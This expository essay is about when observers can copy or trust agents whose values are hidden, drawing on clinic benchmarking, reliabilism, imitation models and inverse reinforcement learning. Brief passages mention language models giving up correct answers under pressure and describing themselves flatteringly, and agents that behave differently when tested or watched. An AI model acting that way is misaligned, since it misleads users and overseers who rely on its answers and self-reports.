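# Imitating and Trusting Agents Whose Values Cannot Be Observed

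## What the observer sees and what stays hidden

An observer can see what another agent achieves but not what the agent values or how it weighs one thing against another. The observer must still decide whether to copy the agent, adopt its values or rely on it. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists all study versions of this problem. An agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, an organisation or an AI system. Opacity is the observer's lack of access to the process that produces the agent's behaviour.

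Cystic fibrosis care is a well-documented case. The disease is inherited and damages the lungs and digestion, and more than 200 American care centres send patient data to a national registry. Lung function and nutrition vary a good deal from centre to centre, even after adjustment for age, income and other differences among patients. One earlier analysis found that patients at a "top 10" centre lived about seven years longer than patients elsewhere. Any centre with worse figures would like to know what the best ones do. But Boyle, Sabadosa and colleagues explain in *Key findings of the US Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's clinical practice benchmarking project* that the registry does not capture most of the daily practices and attitudes that make a care team successful. So in 2006 and 2007 the foundation sent teams to 20 top programmes, for about a day each, to watch clinics and interview staff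 and families.

The visitors learned about practices that tables of outcomes don't include. Programmes whose patients had outstanding lung function gave antibiotics after only a few days of symptoms and played down worries about bacterial resistance. In a later survey of adult programmes, those in the top quarter for lung function reported starting antibiotics after 3.7 days of persistent symptoms, compared with 8.7 days for those in the bottom quarter.

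That relaxed attitude to resistance could reflect a priority or a belief. The staff may know the risk and accept it for the sake of their patients' lungs now, or they may think the risk is small. They would write the same prescriptions either way. An agent's evaluative structure consists of what it values, how much weight it gives each thing, and how it turns these into choices. Even a day inside the clinic would not reveal all of it.

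### Four kinds of evidence

Before the visits, outsiders could see outcomes. The visits also let them see actions and hear the staff's own explanations. A single overall score is a fourth kind of evidence, and each kind has different weaknesses.

Actions in known situations are rich evidence, as when a visitor knows a patient's condition and sees what the team does about it. But a single choice shows only which option a person prefers, not how strongly. As Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024) point out in *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, a person picks option A over option B whether A is worth twice as much to them or ten times as much. Choices over many different options narrow this down, and so can the time a choice takes, because people hesitate when two options are close in value. Bavard and colleagues had 46 observers watch recordings of 16 people dividing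 points between themselves and a stranger, then estimate each person's preferred split. The estimates correlated with the true preferences at 0.84 when observers saw the choices and at 0.41 when they saw only how long each choice took (1 would be a perfect correlation). Estimates were no better when observers saw both than when they saw only the choices.

An observer that sees outcomes but not actions can still learn something about how the world works. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (2011) describes an observer that watches how situations change around a more experienced agent, uses those changes to improve its own model of the environment, and plans for its own goals. The method works even when the observer cannot see the other agent's actions and the two have different goals.

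Outcome figures can also mislead, because an agent may improve them by choosing its cases. American fertility clinics must by law report their success rates. *Public reporting of IVF outcomes influences medical decision-making and physician training* (Gunderson, Jungheim and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2012 survey of fertility doctors in which 264 of 281 thought that other practitioners at least sometimes turned away patients with poor prospects to raise those rates. This is weak evidence of how common the practice was, because the answers are opinions about colleagues and fewer than a third of the doctors surveyed responded. Still, turning away such patients could raise a clinic's success rate without any improvement in treatment.

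An aggregate score hides more. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, gives most hospitals a rating of one to five stars based on up to 52 measures in five groups. The research firm Advisory Board (2026) lists the weights as 22% for each of four groups and 12% for the fifth. According to CMS's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026), 15 hospitals were limited to four stars this year because they were in the lowest quarter for safety. Without that limit, they would have received five stars because of their strength in other areas. An aggregate moral measure is a score that combines aspects of an agent's conduct, such as honesty and fairness.

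Finally, the observer can ask the agent about its values. The agent's answer is the only one of the four sources that addresses values directly, but it often predicts behaviour poorly. In Gunderson and colleagues' survey, 97% of the doctors believed that public reporting affected how others practised, while 43% admitted that it affected their own decisions. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the values that people and language models (AI systems that produce text) endorsed on a questionnaire with the values expressed in their decisions in everyday scenarios. The correlation was 0.41 for people and 0.32 for the models.

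In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this more strictly in language models. They measured how often 12 model configurations showed behaviours such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure, and asked each model to predict its own rates. When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions were almost unrelated to their behaviour, with a correlation of 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking the same about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. The only dependable effect of the word "you" was to make the answers more flattering. This evidence suggests that the models had a rough theory of how AI assistants behave, with little in it about themselves.

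### Three decisions

Copying an action, adopting an agent's values and trusting the agent in new situations are separate decisions. Evidence that supports one may not support another, as the example of the cystic fibrosis centres shows.

A clinic can copy another clinic's practice only if it can see what that clinic does, and a registry that records only patients' outcomes doesn't show this. Once the practice is visible, copying it may require very little knowledge of values. Between 1972 and 1981, cystic fibrosis patients in Toronto grew better and lived longer than those in Boston. Toronto's clinic had replaced the usual low-fat diet with a high-fat, high-calorie one, and a 1988 comparison of the two cities helped change nutrition throughout the field. Other clinics didn't have to study what Toronto's doctors valued, because everyone concerned wanted the patients to live.

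That shortcut does not work when aims differ. The benefit of copying depends on both the other agent's competence and how similar its values are to the observer's (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2025, *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning*). In their example, a vegan in a restaurant should not copy a meat-eater's order just because the meat-eater knows the menu better.

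Adopting values is a larger step than copying one practice, such as early antibiotics. A centre that comes to share the relaxed attitude to resistance will also decide differently in cases that no visitor saw. The foundation's ranking cannot justify this, because the foundation selected programmes on lung function and nutrition, not resistance. The staff's explanations are more useful, since a visitor can judge the reasons on their merits. A stated value may be worth adopting even if the people who state it don't live by it, though their stating it is then a bad reason to trust them.

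Trust here means relying on an agent in situations where nobody has checked its conduct. Suppose a parent is choosing a centre for a child. If the child resembles the patients in the registry, good outcomes are a decent reason to rely on the centre, even if the parent knows none of its treatments. So the outcome figures can justify a family's trust even though they don't show a rival clinic what to copy. But if resistant infection is already the main danger for this child, the record is much less reassuring, because the programmes whose patients had the healthiest lungs tended to discount that danger.

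### Values, planners and regret

A state, *s*, describes the situation the agent is in, and an action, *a*, is something the agent can do there. A policy, π, specifies what the agent does in each state, either as a single action or as a probability for each possible action. A reward function, *R*, assigns a number to each action in each state, according to how good the action is by the agent's own standard.

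Between the reward function and the policy there has to be some procedure that turns the one into the other. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call it a planner, *p*, and write

p(R) = π

The planner contains all of the agent's skill, as well as its biases, lapses and false beliefs. A perfectly rational planner returns the best policy for whatever reward function it receives. A noisily rational planner chooses better options more often, with probability rising exponentially with their value. The agent's evaluative structure is the pair of its planner *p* and its reward function *R*.

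In the clinic, the state might be a patient with four days of coughing, and the action might be a prescription. The policy is the team's practice for all such patients. The staff may know the danger of resistance and accept it, which is a fact about *R*, or they may underestimate it, which is a fact about *p*. An observer who had watched the clinic long enough to predict every prescription would know π completely but could still be unsure which of these was true.

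Regret measures how much worse a policy does than the best available one. Let *V*(π, *R*) be the total reward that an agent can expect from following π, starting from a given state and counting by *R*. Then

regret of π by R = (highest V that any policy achieves by R) − V(π, R)

Regret depends on the reward function used to measure it. A policy of giving antibiotics early might have no regret if only this year's lung function counts, but a lot if resistance ten years later counts too. An observer who copies the policy but has different values may therefore have regret that the original agent does not.

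### Bayes' rule in odds form

How far should a piece of behaviour shift an observer's opinion about what lies behind it? Bayes' rule gives the answer. In its ordinary form, the probability of a hypothesis *H* after seeing evidence *E* is P(*H* given *E*) = P(*E* given *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*). Write this out for two rival hypotheses and divide one line by the other. The awkward term P(*E*) cancels, leaving

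odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second.

Suppose a visitor wants to know whether a clinic gives antibiotic resistance light or heavy weight, and initially thinks heavy weight is twice as likely. The odds for light weight are 1 to 2. The visitor sees the team prescribe antibiotics for a mild cough on the fourth day. If a light-weight clinic would do this 60% of the time and a heavy-weight clinic 15% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 4, and the odds become 4 to 2, or a probability of two thirds. A second such case brings the odds to 8 to 1, provided the two cases are independent given the weight the clinic places on resistance.

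But both kinds of clinic would treat severe pneumonia at once, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, even after a thousand patients. Evidence changes the odds only to the extent that the rival hypotheses predict different things. The 60% and the 15% also came from an assumption about the clinic's planner, meaning how reliably the clinic acts on its priorities.

### How people learn by watching

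Psychologists have found that people use several strategies when they watch others. Bavard and colleagues name three: learning from the rewards others receive, copying their actions, and inferring their beliefs and intentions. In *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, Morishita and Suzuki (2026) attribute the first two to different kinds of surprise. People learning from rewards adjust when someone's payoff is better or worse than expected, while people learning from actions adjust when someone makes an unexpected choice. Because "emulation" can mean either learning from others' rewards or pursuing their goals, plain descriptions of the strategies are less likely to be misread.

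In *No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies*, Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman used a fishing game to separate copying from inferring goals. The game has three boats, each of which mostly catches one kind of fish and occasionally another. Only one kind earns points at any time. A mentor knows which, and always takes the better of the two boats on offer. At the start of each round, players watch the mentor take a boat with a 20% chance of catching the valuable fish, because the only alternative has no chance. The mentor then takes a boat with an 80% chance, and finally the 20% boat again. The player must then choose between the 20% boat and the 80% boat. Copying the mentor's latest or most frequent choice leads to the 20% boat, while working out which fish the mentor was after leads to the 80% boat. Because the mentor never errs, each choice has a likelihood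 of 0 or 1 under any hypothesis about which fish is valuable, so a player applying Bayes' rule can rule out a hypothesis from a single choice. A mixture of inferring the goal and repeating the mentor's last choice best fitted the behaviour of the 226 players in the analysis.

Observers cannot always see the rewards that others receive. Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, had 43 people watch others play slot machines that paid out in food, without showing them the food. One player shared the observer's tastes and another had dissimilar ones. Copying the second player would have led to the foods the observer liked least. Yet observers picked the best machine for themselves about equally often after watching either player. A model in which they worked out what each machine paid fitted their choices better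 than a model of imitation, even one that could reverse its preferences when the player's tastes were dissimilar.

The inference succeeded because the experiment had already given participants part of the information they needed. Collette and colleagues' participants had learned each player's tastes and only had to work out the machines. Levy and colleagues' players knew the boats and knew that the mentor made no mistakes. Outside the laboratory, an observer may have to infer both the agent's values and its competence from the same behaviour.

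### Three views

People disagree about what an observer may conclude when an agent's values are hidden. On one view, an observer who wants what the agent reliably achieves has reason enough to copy it or rely on it without finding out what it values.

Others hold that the observer must first infer the agent's values, because otherwise it cannot tell which actions are worth repeating or what to expect of the agent in other situations. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) attempts this by inferring a reward function from observed behaviour.

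Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone cannot determine what an agent values, because many different pairs of planner and reward function produce the same policy. Anyone who infers values from behaviour must therefore make assumptions that go beyond the behaviour.

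## The view that good results are reason enough

A parent may rely on a cystic fibrosis centre because of its good results, without knowing why it prescribes as it does. Process reliabilism, a theory the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in his 1979 paper "What Is Justified Belief?", offers a reason why this can be reasonable. In its simplest form, the theory holds that a person is justified in believing something if the belief came from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The person doesn't have to know how the process works, so people could reasonably believe their eyes long before anyone understood the retina.

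Goldman's example is an espresso machine. A bad machine can, by luck, make a cup that tastes as good as one from a reliable machine, but the reliable machine will probably make a good cup tomorrow too. One good cup is therefore weak evidence that a machine is reliable, and a long run of them is much stronger evidence.

### Opaque computers and opaque medicine

In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) apply this theory to computer simulations, which may run through more steps than anyone could check. If justification required checking every step, nobody would be justified in believing the results of a large simulation. Durán and Formanek propose computational reliabilism, the view that researchers may believe the results if the simulation is a reliable process, and that they can gather evidence of its reliability without following each step.

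Durán and Formanek list four sources of such evidence. Researchers can test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match measurements. They can also check whether differently built models agree. Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one with far more detail about people's contacts, closely agreed on when infections would peak, although the coarser one's estimate of the share of people affected was 5–10% higher. The other two sources are the past successes and failures of the techniques involved, and expert judgement, which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak by itself.

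They are stricter than Goldman in one respect. He doesn't require anyone to show that a process is reliable, whereas they expect a researcher who relies on a testing method to have reasons for trusting it. They admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. Durán (2025) has since extended the approach to machine learning.

Checking a program against its equations and having experts judge a model's assumptions give a stronger basis for trust than a track record alone. But these checks require access to the program and knowledge of the assumptions. Someone who sees a clinic or an AI system from outside has little beyond its past results.

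Medicine comes closer to that position. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. Plausible explanations have also misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed otherwise. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. In one trial of people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than those who did not, and researchers stopped the trial early.

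Where knowledge of causes is incomplete, a tested result can deserve more confidence than a good explanation. In diagnostic software, for example, the most accurate programs are often the hardest to interpret. A hospital that chooses a less accurate program because doctors can understand how it works may miss disease that a more accurate but opaque one would have caught.

But a system that is accurate at one task may not be useful for another. One neural network, trained to predict deaths from pneumonia, rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The ratings were accurate because hospitals usually sent those patients straight to intensive care. But a doctor who used them to decide who could safely go home would have sent away some of the people in most danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct how asthma affected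 the predictions. A defender of track records would instead conclude that people should use a system only for the task on which someone has tested it, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose an agent has succeeded in 100 cases and never failed. Let θ be its chance of success in each case, and assume that θ is the same every time and that the cases are independent. Suppose also that the observer initially considers every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The probability of 100 successes in a row is θ¹⁰⁰, so by Bayes' rule the observer should now weight each value of θ in proportion to θ¹⁰⁰. Averaging θ with those weights gives the chance of success next time:

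∫θ¹⁰¹ dθ / ∫θ¹⁰⁰ dθ = (1/102) / (1/101) = 101/102, or about 99%

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The same calculation for *s* successes in *n* cases gives (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

An agent that has handled 100 cases without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 3%. At a rate of 3%, its chance of getting through all 100 cases without failing is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. The chance is even smaller at higher rates, so about 3% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For long records without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of cases. An observer must therefore see about 3,000 cases without a failure to rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above one in a thousand.

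The same record is much weaker evidence that every case in a long future run will succeed. With the uniform prior, the chance that the next 100 cases all succeed is 101/201, or about one half.

All these figures assume that future cases resemble past ones. Suppose that one future case in ten is unlike any in the record, and that the observer gives the agent a 50% chance of success in such cases. The chance of success next time is then 0.9 × 0.990 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 94%. The risk of failure has risen from 1% to about 6%, and even an endless record of success in familiar cases would only reduce it to 5%. The assumption also fails if the agent behaves differently when it detects a test. And the count treats all successes alike, though some may have been due to luck or involved hidden harm.

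### Which cases count as similar

The main objection to reliabilism concerns that word "resemble". Every case belongs to many classes, and the success rate may differ from one class to the next. Conee and Feldman, in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, argue that a reliabilist must say which class matters. PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism* gives the example of someone who believes they are looking at a computer. The belief comes from vision, from vision in good conditions, and from vision in good conditions at that particular place and time. A reliabilist who cannot choose among these hasn't yet said whether the belief is justified.

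The choice of which past cases to count can change a practical decision. Suppose a clinic has treated 100 patients successfully, five of whom had resistant infections, and a new patient also has one. The full record gives a 99% chance of success. The five similar cases give 6/7, or 86%, and at the 95% level they are consistent with a failure rate as high as 45%. Counting the other 95 cases adds much more evidence, but it may not be relevant to a patient with a resistant infection.

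Statistics alone may not be enough to choose the class. The philosopher James Beebe proposed, roughly, using the broadest class that no relevant distinction would split into groups with different success rates. Dutant and Olsson, in *Is there a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, proved that this either fails to pick out a definite class or makes the theory trivial. With enough distinctions, one can keep dividing until each class contains only successes or only failures, so that every true belief counts as reliably formed.

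Reliabilists have several replies. Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, treats much of the dispute as the empirical question of how often people agree in their judgements of reliability. If they usually agree, reliabilists could adopt the classes that people already use. But this may not protect the patient, since everyone might agree on a class that ignores resistance.

Buijsman's reply in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* is more useful for deciding whom to trust. An AI system may be reliable over a substantial range of inputs but unreliable over the full range of possible inputs. Buijsman suggests measuring its reliability over a restricted range, so that failures on remote inputs don't count against a belief based on an input well inside that range. Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem also eases for someone who makes predictions about many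 individuals at once.

A restricted range helps only if the observer can tell whether a new case falls inside it. Someone therefore has to know which differences between cases matter, and they can't learn this from the record alone if those differences never arose. In the clinic, this may be knowledge about lungs and bacteria. A modest form of the view is then still correct, because a parent can trust the clinic without knowing its values, though they need to know something about the disease.

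### How AI agents use a partner's record

AI agents in teams face the same decision when choosing how much of each other's work to check. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured this in a survival game with six language models, none of them among today's strongest. Each of the four players knows the answer to a different arithmetic puzzle, and the four answers combine to form a password. The team escapes if someone volunteers the correct password. In each round, a player may pass, volunteer a password, or pay one of its four coins to see another player's puzzle and solve it. A player who volunteers a wrong password dies. If nobody volunteers, one player dies at random.

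Three of the players were copies of the model under test, and the fourth followed a script so that Chen could control when it was wrong. Players who skip a check save a coin but risk dying from a teammate's mistake, so Chen treated a fall in checking as a sign of trust. The baseline was the same model with no memory of earlier games. The table shows the average number of checks per game.

| Model | No memory | Partner always right | Partner wrong in first game only |
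|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

The four larger models checked about 60–85% less when the partner was always right. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. When the partner was right for three games and then wrong twice, the average rose to 2.51 for Opus and 2.87 for Sonnet.

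The models also differed in which partners they checked. After a single failure in the first game, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at the partner that had failed, up from 7% without memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 28%, up from 3%. That partner's share stayed at about a quarter for Opus and Sonnet, which spread their checks over the whole team, including players that had never been wrong.

The models' reactions depended on the order of the partner's successes and failures, which wouldn't matter if they were only counting them. Sonnet aimed 57% of its later checks at the partner when the partner had been wrong in games 1 and 2, but only 24% when the failures came in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. An observer who thought the partner's reliability might change over time would have a reason to care about order, but would normally give more weight to a recent failure, whereas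 these models gave more weight to an earlier one.

GPT-5.1 kept the most coins in every condition and Gemini 2.5 Flash the fewest. In the games with an unreliable partner, 99% of Flash's deaths happened because nobody volunteered. That result depends on rules that penalise both checking and hesitation, and a game with harsher penalties for mistakes might favour suspicious models. The samples were small, with five runs per model for the reliable partner and ten for each pattern of failures. Because the partner followed a fixed script, the experiment couldn't show how these models would treat a partner that was careful only when someone was checking.

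### Copying what succeeds

An observer who can see an agent's actions as well as its results can also copy those actions. In a series of online programming contests, only 3.8% of entries had at least half new code. Half of all entries scored above 0.9 out of 1 for similarity to the entry then in the lead, according to *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*.

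Copying the leader is riskier when luck affects the results. Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, worked out how to copy then. In his model, everyone in a population chooses from the same set of actions, and each action yields a random payoff between α and ω. After each round, everyone sees the action and payoff of one other person, decides whether to switch, and forgets all earlier rounds. Schlag looked for a rule that would never lower a person's expected payoff, whatever the odds of each action's payoffs.

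The rule "copy anyone who did better" can spread the worse of two actions. Suppose a safe action always yields 0.4, while a gamble yields 1 with probability 0.45 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is better on average, at 0.45. But someone who takes the safe action and meets a gambler switches only if the gambler won, which happens 45% of the time. A gambler who meets someone taking the safe action switches after losing, which happens 55% of the time. The population therefore drifts towards the safe action.

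To find a rule that works, take two actions, *i* and *j*, with average payoffs μᵢ and μⱼ. Someone who used *i* and received *x* meets someone who used *j* and received *y*. Let *g*(*x*, *y*) be the probability that the first person switches to *j* minus the probability that the second switches to *i*. If each is equally likely to observe the other, the expected gain from such meetings is proportional to

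E[g(x, y)] × (μⱼ − μᵢ)

where E denotes the average over everyone's luck. The gain can never be negative if E[*g*] always has the same sign as μⱼ − μᵢ. People see only *x* and *y*, not the averages, but the average of *y* − *x* is exactly μⱼ − μᵢ. So *g*(*x*, *y*) = σ(*y* − *x*) works for any constant σ that is not negative and is small enough to keep the probabilities below 1. Schlag proved that no other form works for all possible odds. The expected gain is then proportional to σ(μⱼ − μᵢ)², which is largest when σ takes its highest possible value, 1/(ω − α). If people also never copy someone who did worse, the rule is

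probability of switching = (y − x) / (ω − α) if y is greater than x, and 0 otherwise

In the example, payoffs run from 0 to 1. A person with the safe action now switches to the gamble with probability 0.6 after seeing a win, so the overall probability of switching is 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27. A gambler switches to the safe action with probability 0.4 after a loss, so the overall probability is 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22. The difference of 0.05 in favour of the gamble equals its advantage in average payoff.

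Another rule achieves the same expected gain with less information. People copy the other person's action with probability (ω − *x*)/(ω − α), where *x* is their own payoff, and ignore the other person's payoff. The rule works because people whose actions yield high payoffs rarely switch.

Schlag's copiers can spread a good action but never discover one. *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell and colleagues, 2010) describes a computer tournament held to study how useful copying is when learners can also explore. The tournament had a first prize of €10,000 and attracted 104 strategies. Each simulated individual could use a behaviour it already knew, try a new one at random, or observe another individual. There were 100 possible behaviours, most with low payoffs, and the payoffs changed over time. Individuals died at random, and those with higher average payoffs over their lives left more offspring with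 the same strategy. After a round of pairwise contests, the ten best strategies competed together.

The winner, *discountmachine*, learned almost entirely by observing. This was surprising because observation took as long as exploration, sometimes gave wrong information, and produced nothing new 53% of the time in the first stage. When the organisers changed the winner to learn only by exploring, it came last. Observation worked because individuals usually performed the best behaviour they knew. Copiers therefore chose from behaviours that others had already filtered, without having to know how the filtering was done. When the organisers removed this filter, copying did badly.

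*Discountmachine* also treated old information with caution. It estimated the present value of a behaviour that had paid *w* when last seen, *i* rounds ago, as

w(1 − p)ⁱ + m(1 − (1 − p)ⁱ)

where *p* is the estimated chance that a payoff changes in any one round and *m* is the estimated average payoff of all behaviours. If *p* is 5% and *m* is 2, a behaviour that paid 10 twenty rounds ago is now worth only about 4.9. The same reasoning applies to a clinic's record from before a change of staff.

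Populations in which everyone used the same top strategy from the tournament tended to have lower average payoffs than populations using less successful strategies, because heavy copiers depend on others to find new behaviours. Even so, *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* reports that a later tournament, in which players could build on earlier improvements, again favoured blind copying. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* notes that several research groups have found that real people copy less than would maximise their payoffs.

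A population of copiers can even behave like a single learner. Soma, Bouteiller and colleagues (2024), in *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent*, show this for a simple rule: pick someone at random and adopt their action with probability equal to their payoff, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let πₐ be the share of people using action *a*, μₐ its average payoff, and *v* the average payoff in the whole population. The action gains πₐμₐ(1 − πₐ) from people who switch to it. It loses πₐ times the sum of πₖμₖ over all other actions *k*. Together these give

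change in πₐ = πₐ(μₐ − v)

so actions that pay more than average spread. Schlag's rule leads to the same equation, divided by ω − α.

Suppose a single agent learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) and chooses action *a* with probability πₐ. After receiving a reward *r* for action *k*, it raises πₖ by *r*(1 − πₖ) and lowers every other action's probability by *r* times that probability. The expected change in πₐ has the same two terms as before, so it is again πₐ(μₐ − *v*). Each person in the population corresponds to one trial. The match is exact only for an infinitely large population, but it shows how a group can settle on the best available action even though none of its members compares the options or knows why one is better.

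Soma and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified model of honeybees choosing a nest site. Bees dance longer after visiting a better site, and other bees follow the first dance they meet, without needing to know how good the site is.

The bees can copy blindly because they all need the same kind of nest. In Schlag's population and in the tournament, too, an action is worth as much to the copier as to the person who used it first, which is not true for a vegan copying meat-eaters.

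## The view that values must be inferred first

When people want different things, an action that succeeds by one person's standard may fail by another's. A training plan that helps a sprinter win medals may be bad for someone who wants to run marathons. An observer who sees only the medals can tell that the plan works but not which goal it serves.

Taylor-Davies and colleagues turn this into a rough formula for the benefit of copying another agent:

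benefit of copying ∝ similarity of values × how well the agent does by its own values

where ∝ means "is proportional to". A track record is evidence about the second factor only. To measure the first, they put each preference on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for indifference. For each feature that matters in the current choice, they take the distance of the observer's preference from 0.5 and multiply it by one minus the difference between the two agents' preferences. Suppose an observer loves yellow items (1) and doesn't care about shape (0.5). An agent at 0.9 for yellow gets a similarity of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and an agent at 0.1 gets 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, whatever shapes the two of them like. If both are equally skilled, the first is nine times as useful to copy.

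When tastes are exactly opposed, the formula gives a benefit of zero, but skill can make the result worse than that. Someone with opposite tastes who always gets what they want never gets what the observer wants, while a less skilled person sometimes does by accident.

Knowing what an agent wants also helps when circumstances change. If a street is closed, a visitor who has only memorised a local's turns to the station is stuck, but one who knows the local was going to the station can find another way. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who therefore called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A copier is also limited by the skill of the person copied, while an observer who knows the goal may find a better way to reach it.

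Taylor-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that inferring values takes far more computation than repeating an action. This extra computation is wasted if everyone wants the same thing.

### From shopping baskets to reward functions

Economists faced the problem of hidden values long before computer scientists did. They once explained choices by how much pleasure people expected from them, but nobody could measure pleasure accurately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Vilfredo Pareto argued that social scientists should therefore use only rankings of options. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed to define preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. Ten years later, he wrote that a consumer "by his market behaviour, reveals his preference pattern", if there is a consistent pattern to reveal.

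A shopper who buys one basket of goods when another was affordable reveals a preference for the first. Suppose apples cost £1 and pears £2, and a shopper spends £10 on two apples and four pears. Four apples and two pears would have cost £8, so the shopper prefers the basket with more pears. The next week the prices are swapped, and the same shopper spends £10 on four apples and two pears, although last week's basket would now cost £8. No fixed ranking in which more fruit is better can explain both purchases. Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference rules out such reversals.

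Samuelson assumed that economists could see what a consumer would buy at every possible price. In 1967 Sydney Afriat dealt with the more realistic case of a finite list of purchases, which Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, explain. Let *x*ₜ be the basket bought on occasion *t* and *p*ₜ the prices at the time. Afriat proved that some utility function (a numerical measure of how much the consumer likes each basket) fits all the purchases exactly when there are numbers *u*ₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that, for every pair of occasions,

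uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of xₛ at prices pₜ − cost of xₜ at prices pₜ)

Here *u*ₜ is the satisfaction from basket *t*, and λₜ is what an extra pound was worth to the consumer at the time. A basket that would have cost more than the one the consumer bought may be better, but by no more than the extra money was worth. A basket that would have cost less must be worse. For the fruit shopper, each basket would have to be worse than the other, so no such numbers exist.

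The theorem shows whether any utility function fits a set of purchases, but usually many different ones do. Household purchases also often fail tests of this kind, so economists have modelled a household as several people with their own preferences who bargain with each other. A clinic or a company may likewise have no single set of values for an observer to find.

Most economists did not follow Samuelson in reducing preferences to choices. If preferring something just means choosing it, nobody can choose by mistake. An observer who wants to learn from an agent needs to allow for mistakes so as to avoid copying them.

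### How inverse reinforcement learning works

Many actions make sense only as steps towards a later goal. A driver who turns away from the destination, for example, may be avoiding a traffic jam. Russell posed the problem of inferring rewards from such behaviour in 1998. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which reward functions make an observed policy optimal.

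Suppose the reward depends only on the state. Let the vector *R* list the reward in each state, and let *P* be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the observed policy. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. The long-run value *V* of each state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next:

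V = R + γPV, so V = (I − γP)⁻¹R

where *I* is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if no other action would lead, on average, to better states. If *Pₐ* is the table of probabilities for an alternative action *a*, this means that

(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every state and for every alternative.

A cat can be in the kitchen or the hall, and at each step it can stay or cross over. It always goes to the kitchen and stays there. The kitchen's long-run value is *R*(kitchen)/(1 − γ), and the hall's is *R*(hall) plus γ times the kitchen's value. The difference between them is *R*(kitchen) − *R*(hall), so the cat's behaviour is optimal for any reward function that gives the kitchen at least as much reward as the hall. Rewards of 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall fit, and so do 100 and 99. Rewards of 0 and 0 also fit, because all behaviour is then equally good.

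To choose among the reward functions that fit, Ng and Russell preferred those that made the observed action much better than the next best one, and those with small rewards in only a few states and none elsewhere. These rules are sensible ways to get a usable answer, but they are not evidence about the agent. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the first rule by itself gives the kitchen 1 and the hall −1, although nothing suggests that the cat dislikes the hall.

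Later methods dropped the assumption that the agent always takes the best action and treated it as noisily rational instead. An observer can then give every candidate reward function a score:

1. List the candidate reward functions and give each a prior probability.
2. For each candidate *R*, calculate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward an agent could expect by that standard if it took action *a* in state *s* and acted well afterwards.
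3. Convert these values into the probability of each action. The probability of *a* in state *s* is exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a*)) divided by the sum of exp(β*Q*(*s*, *b*)) over all available actions *b*.
4. Multiply together the probabilities of all the actions the agent took, multiply the result by the prior, and rescale so that the candidates' probabilities add up to 1.

The number β measures how consistently the agent acts on its values. When β is zero, the agent chooses at random, and when β is very high, it almost always takes the best action. Steps 3 and 4 apply Bayes' rule with noisy rationality as the planner.

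The second step takes the most computation because it requires solving the agent's whole planning problem for each candidate reward function. Researchers also can't list every possible reward function for a task like driving, so they usually describe each state by a few features, such as the car's speed or its distance from pedestrians, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these. A computer then searches for the weights that make the observed driving most probable. Using features saves a lot of work, but the result leaves out anything the driver cares about that isn't among them.

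### When copying pays

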